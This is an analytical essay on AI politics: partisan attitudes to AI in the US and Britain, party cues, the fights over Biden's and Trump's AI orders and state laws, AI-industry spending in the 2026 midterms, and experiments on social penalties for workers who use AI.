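Democrats are more concerned about AI than Republicans are, but they use it more at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses data from the Gallup Workforce Panel, a recurring survey of American workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats said they used AI frequently, compared with 25% of Republicans. Democrats also used it for a wider range of tasks.

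Party itself seems to have little to do with why Democrats use AI more. When Bloom and Makridis compared people with the same level of education, the difference became too small to distinguish from chance. When they also accounted for occupation and industry, it reversed, with Republicans using AI more. Democrats more often work in jobs where AI is useful and for employers who encourage it. A Democratic accountant and a Republican accountant at similar firms would probably use AI about equally often, even if their opinions of it differed.

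The result is about work, where an employer may choose the software, so it cannot show whether Democrats avoid chatbots at home. The original gap is still relevant to campaigners, because shaming people who use AI would target many of the Democrats they may want to recruit.

Democrats' and Republicans' opinions about job loss have started to diverge more than differences in their jobs can easily explain. Bloom and Makridis found no statistically detectable difference through 2025 in how likely members of each party thought it was that AI would displace them. By early 2026, a gap of 4.2 points had opened. In the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages.

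Rutgers found that 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, almost the same share as among Americans in general. Many people evidently use AI despite worrying about it, so how much people use it is a poor guide to whether they approve of it or oppose it.

### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

Voters might also divide over AI because they expect different people to gain from it. The political scientists Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez examined this in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. In a survey, they asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect matters such as prices, product quality and employment, and whether it would complement workers' skills or replace them.

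The researchers used latent class analysis, which groups respondents by similar patterns of answers without first sorting people by age, income or party. Dolan describes four sets of beliefs that emerged. People at one end expected AI to assist workers and bring consumers lower prices and better products. At the other end, a significant part of the public expected it to harm consumers and replace workers so that companies could save money.

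These beliefs predicted what people wanted the government to do. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. The beliefs also divided voters along existing party lines, and Borwein and colleagues concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division.

The method strengthens the finding because it grouped people by their economic beliefs, and they still differed by party. It cannot show whether the beliefs or the party cues came first. Support for delaying job losses is also not the same as support for a pause in frontier development. For example, a law that made it harder to replace call-centre staff would protect jobs without limiting the training of new models.

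Magistro has since begun a project to follow how such beliefs change. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months, and says that no existing dataset tracks these attitudes over time. If fear of replacement rose among Democrats soon after party leaders changed their message, and not after layoffs, that would be evidence for party cues over economic experience as the cause.

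### Left and right in Britain

British evidence shows that people on the left and right can differ over AI without Trump's influence. Labour, the main party of the British left, has governed since July 2024 and promoted AI as a "golden opportunity". Yet *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) found that people with left-wing views were generally less positive about AI than those with right-wing views.

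The researchers asked a national panel how beneficial and how worrying eight uses of AI were. They subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating to get a score between −3 and +3. Positive scores meant that benefits outweighed concerns. The researchers used standard questions about political values to identify the most left-wing and most right-wing thirds of respondents. They also identified the most libertarian third, who put more weight on personal freedom, and the most authoritarian third, who put more weight on order.

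| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition by police | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Large language models, such as ChatGPT | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Predicting loan repayment | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
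| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

The left and right differed most over welfare and policing, where AI would help the state decide how to treat people. They barely differed over large language models, the kind of AI that frontier companies mainly build. Libertarians were warier than authoritarians of facial recognition but more relaxed about driverless cars. A person's politics therefore predicts their view of a particular use of AI better than their view of AI as a whole. The associations were fairly weak, but most held after adjusting for age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills.

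People on the left mostly saw similar benefits to people on the right but worried more. For example, 36% of the left and 35% of the right thought mental health chatbots were beneficial, but 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned about them. The left also worried more about job losses for every use where the survey asked about that risk. For robotic care assistants, 62% of the left and 44% of the right were worried about job losses.

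Both sides supported regulation. Laws that prohibit some uses of AI and guide the rest would make 76% of people on the left and 70% of people on the right more comfortable with it. Income and digital skills were more strongly related to that preference than politics was. This agreement between left and right resembles the American agreement about human control and has the same weakness, because people can support the idea of a law without accepting a particular one.

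British and American conservatives have not always seen AI in the same way. Sippy and colleagues cite earlier research finding that American conservatives tended to consider AI risky but opposed regulating it. In Pew's early figures, Republicans were also more worried about AI than Democrats. A conservative outlook can evidently support either enthusiasm or alarm, so ideology alone is unlikely to have turned American conservatives towards AI after 2023. Party leaders therefore have plenty of room to influence how conservatives react.

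### Whether the parties absorb AI

AI could become one more issue that divides liberals from conservatives, or it could cut across the parties and unite some Sanders supporters and some Bannon supporters against the rest. Saunders's map of four elite factions suggested that it would cut across them. The economist Arnold Kling objected that only the college-educated core of the Democratic Party cared much about AI, and that this group had simply added AI to an "Omnicause" of things activists already opposed.

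Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, largely concedes the point about voters. In January 2026 he had written that AI would enter party politics as trade and immigration had, by activating old divisions. But he still argues that donors, officials and policy experts have split in a new way, because the labour left and the populist right now share an enemy. He thinks this split could spread to voters in two ways.

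In spring 2026, about 20% of Democrats viewed AI favourably and 56% unfavourably, while Republicans split evenly at 33% each. Saunders suggests that one reason for Democrats' hostility is that AI threatens to make a college degree worth less, and education now divides the parties more cleanly than income does. A Democrat whose career and social standing rest on her education may feel this as an attack on who she is, which is harder to settle with a compromise. Saunders acknowledges that this theory doesn't easily explain why older, white Democrats account for much of the hostility, while younger Democrats with degrees, who have more to lose, are slightly more favourable to AI. He also thinks dislike of the industry's best-known figures, such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, helped turn Democrats against AI quickly.

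The other route is through electricity bills. Saunders argues that anger about who pays for data centres appeared first in rural and Republican places, such as Festus, Missouri, where voters removed half the city council over a data centre. Disputes over bills are easier to negotiate than disputes over identity, but people do not need a degree or an interest in national politics to resent a bill.

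An experiment by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues supports his analogy with trade. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, they asked 6,000 people to judge scenarios whose features varied. The researchers argue that opinions of AI and of globalisation have common foundations, since both promise lower prices and new jobs but threaten existing ones. Opposition to free trade once came from parts of both parties, so the resemblance does not show which party AI's opponents will join.

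Saunders proposes a test that could prove him wrong. Following the political scientist Andy Hall, he expects a mass reaction if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. The revolt against data centres could also spread enough to have a similar effect. If either happens and voters still do not divide over AI within an election or two, he will conclude that the new split was only a dispute among donors. Kling predicts that by 2028 Democrats will boo anyone who praises AI at their convention, which would be good evidence of absorption.

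An essay in City Journal, a conservative magazine, argues that AI does not divide the country along the usual lines. It relies on polling by Echelon Insights, which sorts voters into seven "tribes" by their views of technology, energy and finance. But the figures partly undermine the argument. A largely Republican tribe that is optimistic about innovation has a net favourability towards AI of +56, meaning favourable views exceed unfavourable ones by 56 points. A centre-left tribe that is also broadly in favour of technology stands at −6. Since both groups like innovation, much of that 62-point difference is probably political. Its writers want to build a pro-AI majority from several of these tribes, which gives them a reason to stress what crosses party lines.

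Pew's figures favour absorption, because liberals and conservatives have moved apart while moderates have stayed put. Local data centres are the main exception. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed building one in their community. The 24-point gap between the parties is wide, but a majority of each was opposed. When the researchers asked people why, 28% mentioned the environment and 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A Republican can therefore oppose a local data centre without adopting a left-wing view of AI.

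In CBS News' exit polls for the November elections, most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, even though most Republicans were opposed too. In the August survey, opponents had been more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after allowing for their party, ideology and demographics. The survey's researchers suggest that the issue helped the Democrats win. It may have, but voters who had already decided to punish Trump could also have taken up opposition to data centres because he disliked it.

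Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who put data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to Republican candidates also having turned against data centres, which left Democrats little to gain by attacking them. The ballot measures won in places as different as California, Kansas and North Dakota. Trump had loudly defended data centres, telling Americans to go without one if they wanted to live in "squalor". Most Republicans still opposed having a data centre near their homes, which suggests that they did not simply take their views from him.

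## Whether one side's opposition makes the other speed AI up

Republicans have warmed to AI while Democrats have turned against it. Campaigners who want to stay out of party politics fear that Democratic opposition helped cause the Republican shift, and that each left-wing attack on the industry gives Republicans another reason to protect it. But the two changes could have separate causes, and Republican voters' warmer views speed AI up only if their party then removes rules or helps companies build.

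### Four routes to acceleration

Opposition to AI on one side could lead to faster AI on the other by four routes:

- Voters copy their own leaders, who have come out in favour of AI.
- Voters react against the other side's leaders, who have come out against it.
- Companies that feel threatened by one party move their money to the friendlier one.
- A new government undoes the rules its predecessor made.

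Opposition to AI cannot backfire just because voters copy their own party's leaders. If Trump praises AI and his voters follow him, the left contributed only if its attacks on AI prompted his praise. But voters can also react against the other party without any cue from their own leaders. A Republican might warm to AI just from hearing that Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and campaigners could avoid some of that reaction by choosing a different messenger.

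A different messenger would do less to stop companies from moving their money to the friendlier party. They move it because they expect the other party to cut their profits, and polite regulation can cut profits as much as the angry kind. Repealing a rule leaves AI developing no faster than if the rule had never existed. For opposition to have sped AI up, the new government has to go further than repeal, for example by also blocking rules made by others.

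### Party cues and climate change

Political scientists have studied the first two routes closely in the case of climate change. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became more sceptical of climate science in reaction to cues from Democratic leaders. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into quarterly measures of scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and annual measures from 1986 to 2014, and used software to measure the content of news coverage, including cues from each party. Scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with the cues, especially those from Democrats.

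That pattern could arise without any reaction against Democrats. A proposed carbon tax might prompt speeches by Democrats and advertisements by oil companies in the same month, and the advertisements, rather than the speeches, might cause the scepticism. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They present it as further evidence that the cues cause the scepticism. An experiment can isolate the effect of a cue on the day someone reads it, but a real campaign lasts for years and competes with many other messages.

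Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but had no influence on their rejection of evolution. Doubts about climate change also varied with what political elites were saying, over time, between countries and in an experiment. Conservatives who follow the news hear their own leaders as well as Democrats, so copying their leaders explains these findings at least as well as reacting against Democrats does.

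The contrast with evolution suggests that some opinions barely respond to party cues. Opposition to a data centre next door seems to be one of them. Voters' views on the speed of frontier development are probably easier to sway, because few people have experience of it to judge by.

Pew's polls contain one faint sign that Republicans reacted against Democrats, which is that Republicans' concern about AI dipped in 2024, while Biden was regulating it. But they may have been copying Trump, who was campaigning against Biden's AI policy. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly divide Republicans into three groups, tell one that Democratic leaders want to slow AI down, tell another that Republican leaders want to speed it up, and compare both with the third, which would hear neither message.

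### How a new issue finds its party

Chance may decide which party takes which side. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, recruited 4,581 people for two online experiments, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In each experiment, they divided the participants at random among ten separate "worlds" and asked for their views on up to 20 statements about unfamiliar subjects on which neither party had much of a position.

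In two of the worlds, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, they saw each statement in blue if Democrats in that world had so far been more likely to agree with it, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if both parties had been equally likely to agree. Each answer then helped determine the colour the next person saw.

In the first experiment, the colours more than doubled the partisan divide. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was 10 points without the colours and 29 points with them. Among weaker partisans, the gaps were 8 and 21 points. In one of the worlds with colours, the parties took opposite sides on a statement about robot lawyers, though no statement produced a significant divide in the worlds without colours.

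On 13 of the 20 statements, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another. The first few people to answer had a large influence, because everyone after them saw the colour they had set. The gap between the parties among the first ten people predicted the later gap fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Opinion in the worlds without colours predicted it poorly, with a correlation of 0.18.

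The second experiment was a game in which participants could win $100 by predicting which party would favour each statement. They first had to choose a likely reason for the parties' positions. The first ten people mattered less than in the first experiment, with a correlation of 0.42, and opinion in the worlds without colours mattered more, with a correlation of 0.69. Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks drew people's attention from the colours to the statements.

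These results give some support to advocates who want champions in both parties before opinions settle. They do not show that opposition backfires, because each colour gave participants information about both parties at once. A Republican who rejected a blue statement might have been following Republicans or avoiding Democrats. Macy and colleagues note that once an issue has tipped towards one party, it is hard to tip back. Americans' concern about AI nevertheless changed sides within a few years, perhaps because of presidents, lobbyists and news reports, which the experiments left out.

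### How environmentalism became partisan

Environmentalism started with support from both parties and later became partisan. Jeffrey Heninger wrote a history of that change for AI Impacts, a research group that mostly studies the future of AI, because he wanted to know whether the same could happen to AI. His *Environmentalism in the United States* cites a Pew survey that asked whether each of 21 policies should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The partisan gap was 47 points on protecting the environment and 46 on climate change, about ten points wider than on any other policy. AP-NORC's partisan gap on whether AI is developing too fast is less than half the size of those two gaps.

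Conservatives once led on some environmental issues. In AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Heninger notes that President Ronald Reagan praised the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, and that the Senate ratified it unanimously. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister, used a 1989 speech to the United Nations to call for a conference on climate change. The gap between the American parties on the environment was shrinking in the 1980s, and Republicans turned against environmentalism only after 1990. Heninger concludes that small-government ideology cannot explain the change, because Republicans had held it throughout.

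He blames two alliances. Environmentalists and climate scientists worked with Democrats in Congress, above all Al Gore, and did not seriously look for a Republican of similar standing. Fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations. Fossil-fuel companies had not strongly preferred Republicans before then, but Republicans were friendlier to business, and conservative think tanks were willing to take the industry's money and publish doubts about climate science.

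Democrats then proposed policies that were easy to attack. President Bill Clinton's energy tax of 1993 was extremely unpopular, and Republicans won the House the following year. In 1997 Clinton's administration accepted the Kyoto Protocol, which put no limits on developing countries' emissions, even though the Senate had just voted unanimously against any treaty of that kind. Overall support for action was the same in surveys before and after the public debate over Kyoto, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it. Liberals and conservatives have moved apart on AI in much the same way.

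*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a critique on LessWrong, disputes Heninger's claim that environmentalists could have kept environmentalism from becoming partisan. The reviewer found very little evidence that Republicans were still open to persuasion in the early 1990s, and none that environmentalists had dealt only with Democrats. The reviewer's alternative theory is that the conflict was unavoidable because serious climate policy threatened companies powerful enough to win over a party. Heninger can answer that environmentalism is far less partisan in Britain, France and South Korea, but the reviewer thinks the United States is too unusual for the comparison to settle much.

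The dates support the reviewer on one point. The fossil-fuel companies organised in 1989, under a Republican president, when climate policy still had support in both parties. The threat of regulation was therefore enough to make them organise, even before the issue was associated with the left. AI companies may likewise fight any rule that threatens their profits, whoever proposes it. They are less united than the fossil-fuel companies were, though, since Anthropic funds campaigns in favour of regulation.

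Partisanship also made climate policy unstable. As AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* recounts, Clinton negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and George W. Bush refused to carry it out. Obama negotiated the Paris Agreement, Trump left it, and Biden rejoined. Yet Republican administrations have had little success in cutting the size or budget of the Environmental Protection Agency. A president can reverse an executive decision alone but needs Congress to cut an agency's funding.

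### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden regulated AI by executive order, which made his policy easy to undo. His order of October 2023 required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and directed federal agencies to address harms such as discrimination. The order did not stop anyone from training a model. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the order, claiming that it hindered innovation and imposed radical left-wing ideas on AI. Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025.

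The platform's complaint about left-wing ideas is the clearest evidence that Republican leaders rejected an AI policy partly because they associated it with the other side. But Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day, so he may have revoked the AI order without any special dislike of AI regulation. He revoked it even though it was mild and Biden's officials had worked closely with the leading AI companies, which is discouraging for campaigners who hope that a moderate tone will protect their policies.

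Industry money may partly explain the platform's promise. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who invest in AI start-ups, announced their support for Trump about a week after the platform appeared. They objected to Biden's AI policy, but also to his treatment of cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains. Their endorsement came too late to have produced the promise, although other technology investors were already raising money for Trump. But Elon Musk, who became Trump's largest donor, is unlikely to have backed him to escape AI safety rules, because Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and supported California's SB 1047.

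The repeal probably did little to speed up frontier development, since companies had trained ever larger models while the order was in force. Trump's support for building data centres may have mattered more, but Biden had supported that too, and in his last week in office he signed an order to open federal land to AI data centres. Both presidents wanted to keep America's lead over China, which gave them a reason to support construction regardless of the other party's position.

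### The fight over state laws

Republicans in Congress were much less willing than Trump to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If Republican senators opposed whatever Democrats wanted, most of them would have voted to keep it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, helped lead the effort against it, and the governor of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, organised other Republican governors against it. The margin overstates how much senators agreed, because even Ted Cruz, the Republican who was the moratorium's chief sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

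In December 2025, Trump acted without Congress, ordering his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, see the order as part of a courtship between Trump's movement and the big technology companies, and argue that it defied voters in both parties. In a May 2025 survey of likely voters, more than 70% wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. In a December poll, support for more regulation exceeded opposition by 48 percentage points.

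These polls make it unlikely that voters pushed Trump into the order, either by copying their leaders or by reacting against Democrats. Pressure from the industry is more plausible, since AI companies wanted a single national standard instead of different rules in each state. Trump cited competition with China, and nobody outside the White House knows how much each reason mattered to him. Hostility to the left also played some part, because the order singled out Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms as an example of ideological bias.

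Trump's order is the closest the record comes to opposition causing acceleration. Without state laws, Trump would have had nothing to preempt. But the laws provoked the industry because they would have cost it money and limited what it could do, and Republican states had passed some of them. Nathan Sanders and Schneier describe the order as challenging voters from California to South Dakota. Campaigners could have avoided the conflict by demanding nothing, but keeping their demands nonpartisan would not have been enough.

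Some Republicans continued to resist after the order. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, kept arguing for state AI rules, and Hawley kept attacking the companies. Nathan Sanders and Schneier thought in March 2026 that local anger over data centres might grow into a national movement and divide Trump's coalition. The Republican resistance shows that Democratic support for AI rules has not made all Republicans oppose them. But resistance to preemption does not always mean support for slowing AI, because a governor has his own reasons to defend his state's powers.

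### The order against Anthropic

In early 2026 the administration punished Anthropic, an American AI company. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered all federal agencies to immediately stop using its products after the company refused to give up its safeguards on weapons and surveillance.

The order is poor evidence that the left's opposition speeds AI up. It took a large customer away from Anthropic, which trains frontier models, and if anything that would slow the company down. Anthropic's conditions limited how the government could use its AI, not how quickly anyone could build it. The company also set those conditions itself, without any Democratic law requiring them.

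The dispute could still affect AI safety by showing other companies that they may lose government contracts if they keep safeguards. If they dropped their own restrictions in response, the government could put AI into weapons and surveillance systems sooner, even if companies trained new models no faster. The cause would then be the government's wish to control how it uses AI, and the government might have reacted the same way to a company nobody associated with the left.

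### Trump's refusal to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman, who head two of the largest AI companies, called for a slower pace, and Trump refused. Since the request came from inside the industry, his refusal is hard to explain as either a reaction against Democrats or obedience to the companies. His own views and his concern about China explain it better, because neither depended on who was asking.

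By then, slowing down already had left-wing associations, because Bernie Sanders had been calling for a moratorium for months. Anthropic was also on bad terms with the White House. OpenAI was in a better position to persuade Trump, because its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Republicans. But Altman and Amodei did not speak for all AI investors, and those who wanted to keep building also had Trump's attention.

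### AI money in the 2026 elections

In the midterms, after regulation had become a national issue, wealthy technology donors clearly preferred Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Gabby Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas alone. These donors have other interests, including taxes and cryptocurrency, so not all of this money was a response to AI regulation.

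Leading the Future, the industry's specialised AI network, divided its support between the parties. It is a group of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes its two arms, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First, receives money from Anthropic and supports candidates in both parties who favour stricter rules. Much of the contest over AI policy therefore took place within each party, which did not happen with fossil-fuel money.

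The two networks' success rates are weak evidence of what voters think of AI. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. But Leading the Future backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had no real record on AI.

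Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Since the losing side spent almost twice as much, money alone cannot explain the result. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who like Bores wrote state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

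The AI industry became more cautious as public hostility grew. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs changed tactics when they met opposition from both parties. The two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's count as relayed by HR News. In September, Brockman also backed out of a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

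This retreat is evidence that hostility doesn't always make the industry fight harder. It may also have made some of the industry's campaigning less visible, because Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can pay for advertisements about AI without naming its donors.

The industry lost most of the risky races it did enter. Its largest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing her according to UA.News (*Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*), or just over $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

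White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with results by the following morning. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of them. Crypto and AI committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Cryptocurrency accounts for much of this spending, since its main super PAC spent $166 million over the whole election.

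A bad year for Republicans explains at least some of these defeats. Public First wanted stricter rules, yet several of the Republicans it supported also lost, while its Democrats did better. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates friendly to the AI industry, those Republicans should have had some protection. Anger about data centres may have added to the losses, as Chow argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

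Some Democrats intend to use their majority against the industry. Gabby Miller and colleagues quote Casar, who wants the House to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey, who promises technology executives a flood of subpoenas. This could push donors further towards Republicans, but a company that expects Democrats to write the next AI law also has good reason to seek allies among them. Leading the Future already has an organisation for that purpose and plans to spend again in 2028.

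A Democratic president elected that year could revoke Trump's preemption order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Undoing a predecessor's rules can therefore slow AI as well as speed it up, depending on who wins. For campaigners who want a pause to last for decades, a law passed with votes from both parties is much more useful than an executive order from a sympathetic president.

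## Whether shame reduces AI use or only hides it

Stigma against using AI doesn't need votes in Congress, and no later president can revoke it. But it can slow AI only if disapproval makes people use AI less, and Dash suspects that most people keep quiet about their use instead. Experiments confirm that people look down on colleagues who use AI. Workers rely on AI a little less when they can't hide it, but many people who can hide their use do so. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled in eighteen months.

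### How people judge colleagues who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people that tested whether people expect others to judge them for using AI at work, and whether others do. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes how each experiment worked.

The researchers first asked 497 participants to imagine completing a task at work with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

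These fears were justified. Another 1,215 participants read about fictional employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups. Employees helped by a colleague were rated better than those helped by AI, so the penalty was not simply for needing help. It was similar whatever the employee's age, gender or job.

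The researchers then had 1,718 participants act as hiring managers and choose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. To give the managers a reason to judge fairly, the researchers tied their pay to how well their candidate performed a visual task. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose the candidate who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer the daily user.

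The penalty also depended on the work. In the last experiment, 1,006 people assessed candidates for jobs such as writing notes by hand or sending personalised emails. For the digital work, which clearly suited AI, the penalty disappeared, and participants thought AI users were a slightly better fit for it.

Colleagues therefore seem to penalise AI users mainly for looking lazy or incapable, whereas Miller wants people to condemn AI because it endangers everyone. A manager who thinks an employee is lazy for using a chatbot may still be happy for her to use it on a task it does well, and may not object to the company that made it.

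Participants in these experiments judged strangers from short descriptions, and Reif thinks the penalty might be weaker for someone with an established reputation for hard work. But professionals judging work in their own field also penalize AI use. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers review the same piece of code. Reviewers who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, unlike in Reif's experiments, so prejudices about who is good at a job may add to the stigma in some professions.

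Customers can react in the same way. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* reports an experiment in which 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictional family doctors. Participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. A doctor who knew this would have a good reason to stop mentioning AI in her advertisement, but not necessarily to stop using it.

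### Paying to punish AI users

Survey respondents can express disapproval without giving anything up, so Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would pay to act on it. They first recruited 143 people in Britain to count emojis in five crowded grids, and paid them £1 for taking part plus 20p for each correct answer. Most workers could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right.

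The researchers then gave 40p each to 491 other people, drawn from a representative British sample. These people could keep the money or spend some of it, with no gain to themselves, to reduce a worker's bonus. Each penny spent cut the bonus by 5p. Every worker they judged had a perfect score and a £1 bonus, so they weren't punishing poor work. Each participant made 13 decisions about workers who had used AI to different degrees, and the researchers carried out one of those decisions, chosen at random.

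Participants saw how often some workers had actually used AI, but for others they saw only what the worker had reported. The table gives the average percentage of the bonus that participants destroyed.

| Tasks on which the worker used AI | Recorded use | Self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| 5 | 35.8 | 32.3 |

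Participants also destroyed about 10% of the bonuses of workers who had no access to AI, so some were willing to cut a worker's pay whether or not the worker used AI. Using AI on every task raised the loss by about 26 percentage points. The sums were small. Destroying 36p cost the average participant about 7p, and half of participants destroyed 20% of the bonus or less. Workers also kept their £1 fee, so those who used AI on every task lost about 18% of their total pay.

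It is hard to tell how much of this anger was about AI, because the study did not compare AI use with another kind of shortcut. The workers had earned a bonus for counting without doing the counting, and participants might have punished them just as much for copying the answers from a friend.

Niszczota and Grützner describe their results as a double bind, in which people lose if they use AI and face suspicion if they say they don't. Workers who reported not using AI lost 11.5% of their bonus, while workers whose records showed no use lost 9.7%. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than 2p. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the 11.5% loss from the loss for workers without access to AI. The experiment may also have encouraged suspicion, because participants saw claims of no use mixed with admissions of heavy use, and workers could not choose to say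 nothing.

The incentive to lie was much larger than the double bind. A worker who used AI on all five tasks lost about 32p if she admitted it and about 12p if she claimed to have used none. People were suspicious of workers who denied using AI, but not nearly enough to remove the financial incentive to lie.

### When workers cannot hide their use

Researchers need to observe people's AI use directly to find out whether shame changes it. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, did this by hiring 450 American freelancers for a real job in July 2025. He recruited them through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bears, boats and ovens. After answering, each worker saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it if it differed from their own answer.

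The job paid $10, and about 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat it for $20, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. Almog told one group that the specialist would see only how accurate they were. He told the other group that she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Both groups knew he had instructed her to judge only how accurate each worker was likely to be if rehired.

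Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when their use was private and on 26.2% when it was visible, a relative fall of about 14%. On many images, the AI's answer already matched theirs. When the answers differed, they switched 64% of the time in private and 56% of the time when the specialist would know.

This lowered the workers' final accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though rehiring depended on accuracy. Those whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these answers were no more accurate. They also got no better at spotting the AI's mistakes, and did about as well as if they had ignored some of its suggestions at random.

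Almog tried to reassure half of the workers whose AI use was visible by telling them that the specialist already knew they had strong records on Upwork. He expected this to make them less anxious about relying on AI, but it made no detectable difference. Workers often said afterwards that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had tried to meet those expectations by using less AI.

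The reassurance may also have addressed the wrong fear. Almog let workers choose a compliment to appear in their public feedback. Among workers who expected the feedback to show whether they had used AI more than average, 26% chose a compliment about confidence in their own judgement, compared with 12% of those whose use was private. A good record might convince an employer that a worker is skilled, but the employer could still think she follows the AI because she doubts herself.

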